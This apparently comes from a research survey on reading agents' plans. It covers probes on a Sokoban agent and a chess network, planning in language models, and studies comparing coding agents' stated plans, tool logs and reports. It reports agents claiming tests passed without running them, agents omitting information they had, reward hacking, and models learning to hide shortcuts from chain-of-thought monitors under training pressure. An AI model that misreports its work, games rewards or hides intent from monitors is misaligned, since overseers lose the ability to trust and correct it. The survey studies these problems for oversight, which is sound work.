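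- From which side will the agent next enter it?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off it?

Each question has five possible answers, which are the four directions and "never". The correct answers become known only when the episode is over.

Suppose the agent is at (3,2), with columns counted from the left and rows from the top. A box is directly below it at (3,3), and the target is at (5,5). The agent pushes the box down twice, walks around to its left-hand side, and pushes it right twice. At the start, the correct answers are:

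| Square | Agent next enters from | Box next leaves |
|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | above | downwards |
| (3,4) | above | downwards |
| (2,4) | the right | never |
| (2,5) | above | never |
| (3,5) | the left | to the right |
| (4,5) | the left | to the right |
| All others | never | never |

After the first push, both answers for (3,3) change to "never", because the agent won't enter that square again or push another box off it.

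To read the answers from the agent, the researchers trained linear probes. For each square, a probe takes the vector $g$ of 32 numbers that one of the network's layers stores for that square, and computes a score for each answer $k$:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. The vectors $w_k$ contain only 160 weights in total, so the probe has little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting it. The researchers therefore measured performance with macro F1, which gives each of the five answers equal weight.

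Baseline probes were trained on the observed board instead of the agent's memory, because some answers can be predicted from the board alone (the agent never enters a wall, for example). The probes trained on the agent's memory did far better. Adding the surrounding 3×3 block of squares to a probe's input helped the baseline considerably but made little difference to the memory probes. This suggests that the agent stores what it expects to happen on a square at that square's own position in the network.

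The answers for a whole board form a map of arrows. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows mostly trace connected paths for the agent and link boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. The box arrows come close to a sub-goal that a person can read. In the table above, they amount to "the box at (3,3) will end up at (5,5)", which is a state of the board that anyone can check.

The arrows don't show timing, however. With four boxes on the board, a person could see where each one is going but might not know which the agent will move first. Each square also shows only the next event there, so if the agent will cross it twice, the second crossing isn't shown.

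### How the plan takes shape

Bush and colleagues read the probes after each round of internal computation, which let them follow the map as it grew. Paths extended forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed the planned target for a box. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often an agent revises its plan.

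In a further test to measure the improvement, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' scores for predicting what the agent would later do rose over these rounds, so the map was getting closer to the agent's eventual behaviour. An observer should therefore trust a plan read on the very first step less than one read a little later.

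The map also developed alongside the agent's ability to benefit from time to think. The researchers measured both every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The probes' scores correlated strongly with the number of additional levels the agent could solve when it had five steps to think. This would be expected if the agent used the map to plan, but many abilities improve together during training.

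They report evidence of planning in one other game, Mini PacMan. It is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Changing the plan

If the agent acts on the map, changing the map should change what it does. The probes provide a way to do this. Adding the vector $w_k$ to the numbers for a square raises the score for answer $k$:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

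Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. The routes were for the agent to walk in some levels and for a box in others. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector where the long route began, until the agent had made the corresponding move. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

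They used 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, they repeated the experiment with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives average success rates over five sets of vectors.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained vectors | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 34% | 30% | 28% |
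| Box's path, trained vectors | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random vectors worked more often than one might expect, though their success rates for the agent's path had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Some of them must have diverted the agent quite often, so even an arbitrary change to the numbers along a route can be enough to divert the agent from it. The trained vectors were much more reliable, especially in the last layer. In the examples shown, the decoded map also switched to the long route after the intervention, which suggests that the agent had formed a new plan.

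### Path channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains a similar DRC agent in more detail, without using probes. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, and it can be displayed as a picture. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand.

| What the channel records | Number of channels |
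|---|---|
| A box's future movement in one direction | 20 |
| The agent's future movement in one direction | 10 |
| Movement in two or more directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| The positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three rows make up the 59 path channels. For example, a high number at (3,3) in a channel for downward box movement means that the agent will push a box down from there.

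To check these labels, the researchers erased the values that certain channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the gap arises because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%. Most of the long-term plan therefore seems to be in the path channels, although the others evidently also help the network solve levels.

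The channels also supply some of the timing missing from the map of arrows. Some channels mostly predict moves within about ten steps, and others predict later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second box's move until the first box has passed, and then a short-term channel takes over. An observer could use this to tell which box will cross first.

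The researchers then measured how often they could make the agent take a different action by changing the channels directly or by using a probe. Changing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for a probe. For the channels that record the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. These channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. The probes did worse because a probe learns to use anything that helps it predict, so they had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

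### How a path grows

DRC is a convolutional network, so small grids of weights, called kernels, determine how the numbers at one square affect those at nearby squares. The researchers worked out how some of these kernels build a plan. In the example with the box at (3,3) and the target at (5,5), the process would go roughly as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to objects on the board start a path at both ends, with downward movement at the box and rightward movement next to the target.
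2. Plan extension kernels lengthen each path. One kind continues the downward path from (3,3) to (3,4), while another works back from the target, from (4,5) to (3,5). Weaker kernels allow a path to turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels pass these back along a path that leads nowhere, which erases its last few squares and gives other routes a chance.
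4. When two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The box in this example could also go right first and then down, which takes just as many pushes. In a level with this kind of tie, the researchers found that both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. A person who read the channels at the start would have seen two plans and could not have been sure which the agent would follow.

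The agent also does not need to count steps to favour a short route. Paths grow at a limited speed, so a shorter one usually connects a box to its target first.

The researchers used this knowledge to improve the agent. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, but after they multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, it could keep longer paths stable and solved a 40×40 level. They found path channels and the same kinds of kernels in four other networks they trained separately, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. The account is partial because 21 channels have no known function.

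### Look-ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a more complicated game, chess, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They examined Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine that uses a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search, but the researchers removed the search to study how the network alone picks a move. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

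In one of these puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network already represents the rook move, the third in the sequence, when it chooses the knight move.

The researchers tested this by activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied its internal numbers for a single square into a run on the original position, and measured how much the output changed. Patching the square where the third move lands typically had a large effect, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching other squares had much less effect, except for the square where the first move lands and the one the researchers had altered.

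Given the landing square of the first move, a probe could also identify the landing square of the third in 92% of the puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in 15% when applied to a network with random weights. The puzzles were difficult, had one clearly best line, and had all been solved by the network, so these figures don't show how readable its plans are in an ordinary game.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth and even the seventh move, although probes for the seventh had low accuracy. The network also seems to consider more than one line of play, since corrupting the squares involved in one line often made it choose another. The results depended heavily on the type of position, including whether moves landed on the same square and whether checkmate was near. A method that reads the network's plan in one kind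 of position may therefore fail in another.

### When the network finds a move and plays another

An accurate reading of a plan can still give the wrong forecast. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

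The network seemed to look ahead in these puzzles too. The same kind of patching showed that the landing square of the third move was important, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

The correct move was usually a forcing one, such as a check or a capture, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In about two thirds of the puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that its later layers increasingly favour safety over attack. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice of move, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led it to solve 519 it had previously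 failed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

An observer who read the network's look-ahead in one of these puzzles might well have predicted a sacrifice, but the network made a cautious move. Forecasts based on internal plans need to account for what happens between the plan and the final choice.

### Rhymes and articles

Language models produce text one piece at a time, which raises the question of whether they plan ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the representation must also shape the text leading up to that word.

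One of their tests asks the model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate the word "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. Suppressing the features that represented the planned word made the model less likely to write "an".

This is planning one word ahead. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a longer-range example in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose "rabbit" as a rhyme in advance and built the line to fit. The Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that they prepared the rest of the line for it.

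Work on rhymes also shows that a probe can mislead by finding information at a point where the model doesn't use it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line from the numbers the model computes at the preceding line break. The probes did well on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the largest models in three families. They then replaced those numbers with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of Gemma's completions, but had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama, which still relied on the last word of the first line.

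*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a more positive result, with evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Like Hanna and Ameisen, it counts something as planning only if the planned word influences what comes before it. Researchers have not yet settled how common such planning is or how far ahead it reaches.

### Language models that act

Reading several actions in advance is harder in a language model than in DRC. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids 7 to 15 squares wide. They trained a small network to decode the model's first ten actions from its activations. The network predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use its early guesses to work out the later ones.

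Reasoning apparently makes the model's next action easier to decode but the rest of its route harder. The decoder got the next action right 66% of the time from numbers recorded after the model had reasoned about the problem, and 42% of the time from numbers recorded beforehand. Its best result for getting the first five actions all right was 7.3%, from numbers recorded before the reasoning. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time for one action and 0.1% for five.

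The comparison with random guessing leaves some doubt about these results, because a decoder that saw only the grid might also beat chance. Arghal and colleagues don't report such a baseline for plans, as Bush and colleagues do for Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues did check whether larger decoders performed better, a sign that the decoder might be solving the maze itself, and found no consistent advantage. Replacing the model's numbers at one layer, at the positions they had been reading, did not change its behaviour, so it is unclear whether the model acts on what the decoder reads.

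Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied a richer setting, a simulated web shop where an agent searches for products and buys one that fits a request. They also used a 5×5 grid where the agent sees only adjacent squares. They probed for which available action had the better prospects, such as which of two products to click on, rather than for a plan. In the shop, they estimated each click's true value by letting the model continue from it 40 times.

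The table shows how often the probe and the model disagreed about the better action, as a range over three language models.

| | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34–58% of states | 0.1–2% |
| Web shop | 40–44% | 8–13% |

Anyone using the probe to predict the agent's next move in the grid would have been wrong at least a third of the time, because the agent so often failed to choose the better action.

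Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent which action is better without reliably using this information. The probe may also be doing some of the evaluation itself. It was trained on the correct answers, so it may combine facts that the model stores separately and never combines. The probe did identify when the agent needed a detour, where a simple distance rule would fail, so it was at least detecting more than the direction of the goal.

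Shifting the model's internal activations in the direction the probe had learned had weak and inconsistent effects on its choices. A different direction, based on how the activations naturally change when one action becomes better than another, worked more reliably. Steering the largest model with it raised the model's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. As with DRC's agent channels, the best direction for reading a choice was not the best for changing it.

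### Choosing what to look for

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers think to test for. The two questions that Bush and colleagues asked suit Sokoban because nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and every move is from one square to the next. It's much less obvious what to ask about an agent that drives a car. If a probe fails, the agent may have no plan, or it may have a plan that uses concepts the researchers didn't test for.

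Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, provide some evidence of how much the choice of probe targets matters. They gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it planned, but withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues and blocked internet access. Their own system, Station, recovered an average of 76% of the 11 main findings. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%, and their records suggest that choosing unsuitable probe targets early on limited their later work. The underlying language models may have seen the original paper in training, but the weaker systems used the same models, so remembering the paper can't have been enough to produce Station's result.

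Station usually found suitable concepts but had more trouble using them to change the agent's behaviour or explain how the agent planned. For example, Station did not discover that the agent plans from both ends.

The Sokoban and chess researchers also knew where to look. DRC keeps its information about a square at the matching position in its memory, and Leela's network has a separate set of numbers for each square of the chessboard. A language model has no such layout. When Arghal and colleagues tried to read the contents of 11×11 grids from GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe correctly identified about 39% of the squares, and a more flexible one identified 76%. Flexible probes can find information that linear ones miss, but they are also more capable of computing the answer instead of reading it from the model.

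### How long a reading stays valid

A decoded plan describes the agent at one moment. MuZero may choose a different line of play at its next search, and DRC can redirect a box to another target after a few more rounds of computation.

A developer could measure how quickly a plan goes out of date by decoding it at every step and checking how often it matches what the agent does one, five or twenty steps later. An overseer could then judge how much warning a decoded plan can reliably give, but only in conditions similar to those tested. In Sokoban, the board stays as it is until the agent moves, so a plan changes only when the agent revises it. On a road, another driver may brake and cause a car to abandon a plan that an observer had read correctly.

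## Stated plans of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can write its plan in English, whereas a researcher who reads a plan from an agent's internal numbers has to know what to look for. The agent works in a loop. The model produces text that can include a command, such as "open this file" or "run the tests". A program carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Developers train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning, for example with a reward for code that passes its tests.

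The plan stays in the text that the model reads before each later action, so it can influence those actions, whereas a belief map has no effect on what the agent does. But nothing forces the later actions to match the plan. In the hierarchical agents that use sentences as sub-goals, a separate low-level policy has learned to carry out the sentences. In a language-model agent, one model both writes the plan and acts, and its reward usually depends on the result, regardless of how it was reached.

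Agents write several kinds of text about their work. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a faulty login page.

| Text | Example | What it might tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Plan stated to the user | "I'll read the settings, change the login code and run the tests." | The next few steps |
| Reasoning written before an action | "The test only checks for one error code. I could return that code every time." | The next action and the reason for it |
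| Report written afterwards | "The login page works and all tests pass." | The state of the work |

### How closely agents follow their plans

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, actions and reports in 5,851 sessions where developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, commands such as reading a file, editing it or running a program. The software around the agent logs these calls automatically, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

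They translated all three records into the same six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing. A language model picked out the planned steps and the claims in the agents' prose, and some agents also kept a task list. The divergence between a plan $P$ and a log $L$ is

$$\text{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

where $|P|$ is the number of planned steps and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order. If the agent with the login page planned to read, write and execute, but its log shows read, read, write, read, write, then two of its three planned steps appear in order and the divergence is 0.33.

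The average over 2,646 sessions was 0.36, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. A typical session had six planned steps and 59 actions, so the plan didn't mention most of what the agent did. The average excludes more than half of the study's sessions, usually because the researchers could not recover a stated plan.

The measure has errors in both directions. It counts a plan to edit the login page as kept if the agent edits any file, which makes plans look more accurate than they were. But when the researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand, they found that 33 were not in the agent's text, and invented steps can make an agent look less consistent. Many of the plans also covered only the next few steps and were written after the agent had read some of the code. A plan written at the very start may be less accurate.

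Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan. This makes sense, because an agent that finds the fault somewhere unexpected should drop its plan. An overseer who treated every departure from the plan as a warning would raise many false alarms.

It is still unclear how much these plans would improve a forecast. Anyone who has watched a coding agent would expect it to read files, edit them and run tests, even without a stated plan. Researchers could measure the improvement with a test like the one Chung and colleagues ran in Sokoban, showing the agent's plan to some readers but not others and asking both groups to predict its next five actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich didn't run such a test, and earlier research focused on agents' reports rather than their plans.

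### Reports that lean towards the plan

An agent's report describes what has already happened, but people use it to decide whether to let the agent continue. A later session of the agent may also start from the report, and an agent that reads "all tests pass" has little reason to run the tests.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. When they gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the log, its reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Both numbers are low mostly because the reports were short. A typical report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action, so it could credit a typical report with at most four of the 59 actions. Even a perfectly accurate list of four actions would score only 0.13 as a reconstruction of 59.

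The abstract also states that neither number depended on whether the session later needed human correction. However, the paper's results show that the reports' omission rate was slightly higher, by 1.6 percentage points, in sessions where developers later changed the agent's code.

The more interesting finding concerns what happens to the report when the agent abandons its plan. The researchers calculated what share of the report's steps $R$ appears in order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appears in order in the log:

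$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

They call this the repair index. Suppose the agent in the example reports that it changed the login code and ran the tests. Both steps are in the plan, but only the first is in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

The median index was zero across 2,327 sessions, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose steeply with divergence, by about 0.77 between plans followed completely and plans abandoned completely. Part of this trend follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in order, any part of the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the index cannot be positive. The definitions do not require a positive index when the agent abandons its plan, but the index was usually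 positive in those sessions. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed the result.

A reader who has seen the plan is therefore likely to think the report confirms it, especially when the plan was wrong. In one session, an agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files for text and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not conclude that the agent intended to mislead. The model may simply draw on the plan to write a coherent story.

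Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the content of reports more directly in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They examined 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They also studied claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected, and found that 69% of these overstated the agent's success. For example, one agent reported fixing missing database tables, but its new code discarded every instruction that would have created them.

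In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured missing information with 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks. Language models answered the questions from different records, and the agent itself answered them when asked directly.

| Source of the answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
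| The full record, including reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent, when asked | 93.6% |

This is better evidence than the share of actions mentioned, because a short report could contain the answers to most of the questions. The agent evidently had the information and left it out. A supervisor could ask the agent for it, but would have to know what to ask. In one task, an agent noticed that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its reports did not explain this. A supervisor who had read only the reports would have had no reason to ask about it.

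### The case for written reasoning

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is the most readable evidence about its next choice. It is already in words, so observers don't have to guess which concepts to probe for or list candidate goals. It can also contain an idea that no observer had considered, such as changing a test instead of fixing the code. On tasks that need many intermediate steps, the text serves as working memory, so the model's later steps are more likely to depend on it.

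OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) argues for monitoring agents' written reasoning, usually called the chain of thought, to catch reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns reward through a shortcut its designers did not intend. As OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning, its agents found hacks that were more complex and harder to detect. People can't check every action of such agents, but another language model can read their reasoning and flag suspicious passages.

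The same paper describes how this evidence can be lost. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) summarises the finding that when training put enough pressure on models' reasoning, they learned to hide their intent and still hacked a great deal.

### What a penalty on the text does

Google later produced a similar effect by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts during a training run also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The details are in the model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google 2026), which is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026). Anca Dragan had earlier defined legibility for robots in work with Srinivasa.

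During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The mechanism doesn't require the model to understand that anyone is reading. Reinforcement learning treats the reasoning and the action as one piece of output, so it favours whichever combination earns the most reward. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time, a shortcut always passes the tests, and a penalty of 0.8 applies whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

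| What the model writes and does | Average reward for the result | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mentions the shortcut and takes it | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes taking the shortcut and saying so in the reasoning the model's worst option. Training can move the model from there to an honest attempt, but taking the shortcut without mentioning it earns twice as much reward and requires only a change of wording. A designer who saw only the reasoning would then conclude that the penalty had worked, even though the model was still taking the shortcut.

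If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed all of these unmentioned shortcuts, but it might have caught the others, which still made up almost two thirds of the total at the end.

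The evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model. But in a similar Google run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The decline was therefore probably caused by the penalty itself rather than by training in general.

### The case against relying on it

Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a policy helps only if developers manage to follow it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to this kind of pressure in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such accident. Someone reading a model's reasoning usually cannot tell whether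 training has affected it, and the developer may not know either.

Models also differ in how well they control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than all current models, which nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet. A model with a high score would be better able to keep something out of its reasoning if it had a reason to, but the score doesn't show that it hides anything.

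A model can also plan without writing the plan down, as the work on rhymes showed, and new designs may leave more of the computation unwritten. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. If a language model did most of its planning this way, as the DRC agent does in Sokoban, observers would again need probes to find its plans.

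Ordinary users often can't read an agent's reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, which suggests that the passages were summaries.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting bad plans than for ruling them out. An overseer has good grounds to stop an agent that writes that it will edit the tests to make them pass. But an agent may also edit the tests without writing that it will, and the Google run shows that this risk can triple while the text looks increasingly innocent. To find out whether an agent acts on its written plan, a developer could change a step in the text and see whether the next actions change too, much as Bush and colleagues did with the numbers inside their Sokoban agent.

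### Decisions the agent never mentions

Even an honest plan that lists every step can leave out a choice that matters to the user, because neither the user nor the agent thought of it as a choice. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for a class. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and quotes the price for residents. The teacher can check every step against the website and find nothing wrong, but still have to pay a surcharge at the door if some of the children live elsewhere.

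They tested whether it helps to show people the paths an agent did not take. The 48 participants knew some statistics, and each looked at two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For one question they saw a single analysis, and for the other they saw three or nine analyses that made different but defensible choices. The researchers recorded each person's estimate before and after, and calculated how far it had moved towards an extreme result:

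$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{displayed result} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has a weight of 0.5. Showing several analyses lowered this weight by 0.28 on average, and participants' final estimates were closer to the median of all nine analyses. Participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative variable or model.

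However, participants spent more than two minutes longer on the results when they saw several analyses, and they rated both the task and the display as more demanding. Nine analyses helped only modestly more than three and took somewhat more effort, so a small sample may be the better compromise. Two thirds of participants preferred seeing several analyses.

The design probably exaggerates the gain. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result, while the sets of three and nine always included the median. If an agent had chosen a typical analysis, seeing the others would have made less difference. The alternatives also came from human experts rather than the agent, so they show what it could have done, not what it considered doing.

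In *Atlas* (2026), branches show options that an agent considered, each marked as pursued, postponed or ruled out. An ordinary log contained the same information, but people often failed to find it. They gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0, against 3.8 for the log, and all preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why. Eight participants used the abandoned branches as a list of things to try next. A postponed branch may be more useful for forecasting than one that was merely possible, since the agent has already identified it as something it might return to.

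Both of these displays help people review a run. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tried to help users while the agent was still working. Ten of the 12 daily users interviewed said they often watched their agents for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the running text hard to follow. The researchers built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one, which points out decisions the agent has made without being asked and suggests directions to explore. Sidecar cannot act on the work itself, so users can try ideas without disturbing the agent.

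Sixteen people used an agent to build a web application or make a video, with and without Sidecar. With it, they spent less time on unrelated things while waiting, felt more involved in the agent's work, and noticed decisions their instructions had left open, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. They also reported a higher mental workload. Some of this effort was useful thinking about the task, but some went into working out how Sidecar's suggestions related to the agent's work. Suggestions worked best when they were close to the agent's current step, and those about steps too far ahead took the most effort to interpret.

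## Whether explanations help people foresee what an agent will do

People may feel that they understand an agent after reading its plan or studying its expected rewards, but to find out whether they do, researchers have to ask them what the agent will do and check the answers. Few researchers have done this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study. Gyevnar and Towers add that such studies commonly ask people to rate an explanation instead of testing what they can do with it.

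*CausalXRL* (2026) still uses ratings of this kind. Its participants gave an average rating of 4.63 for whether the explanations helped them understand what the agents were doing, and 4.00 for whether they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves. These ratings don't measure whether they would have anticipated the moves correctly.

### Tests with right answers

Gyevnar and Towers turn their three questions about an agent's next action, goal and sub-goal into tests with answers that researchers can mark as right or wrong, and they add a fourth test. The table shows all four for their example of the soldier and the villager.

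| Test | Question about the soldier | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it move north, south, east or west, or attack? | Running the policy |
| Goal | Is it protecting the villager, hunting skeletons or trying to die? | The reward used in training |
| Sub-goal | Is it crossing the nearest bridge or going to the skeletons' cave? | A researcher's judgement |
| Change of action | Which change to the scene would make it act differently? | Running the policy on the changed scene |

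People can do well on the next-action test without understanding the agent, as with the Sokoban agent in a narrow passage. The test also doesn't work for explanations that include the next action, because they give away the answer. Some of these explanations would be among the most useful to a person working beside the agent.

For the goal test, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different rewards, and participants choose an agent's goal from a list. Participants can get the right answer by eliminating the other options, which an observer without a list can't do. The answer marked correct may also be wrong if the agent has learned to pursue something other than its reward, like the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin.

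When participants are asked to predict an agent's sub-goal, an explanation can mention the agent's next action or final goal without giving away the answer. But participants may score well only because they think like the researcher who labelled the sub-goals.

The last test is whether people can say what the agent's choice depends on. In the example, moving the villager three squares closer gives the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton. Researchers can easily check whether a proposed change works, but finding the smallest change that works takes a lot of computing. The test is unsuitable for explanations that show a changed scene, such as images from a reverse world model, because these contain the answer.

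Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that sees no explanation. Without one, a score of 60% could mean that the explanation helped, made no difference or did harm.

### Identifying a Ms. Pacman agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues ran a goal test for *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. In Ms. Pacman, the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different reward:

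- 1 for each dot eaten
- 1 for each energy pill or blue ghost eaten
- 0.5 for each step survived
- −0.5 for each step survived, which encourages the agent to lose a life as soon as possible

They recruited 100 people online. In each question, participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

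- a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training
- a written summary and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map for the next action

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the table, "confident" combines the top two of five confidence levels and "unconfident" the bottom two. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5.

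| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar behaviour | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 38% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 35% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 33% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 18% | 3.23 |

The two explanations that cover the future did best, but only the video was clearly better than guessing for every goal. People's accuracy with the video ranged from 69.3% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. People often confused these two agents, probably because both spend their time eating things. The video is also the closest of the four explanations to watching the agent play. The study didn't include a group that saw no explanation or one that watched the agent carry on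 from the moment shown, so it's unclear whether the video was any better than ordinary observation.

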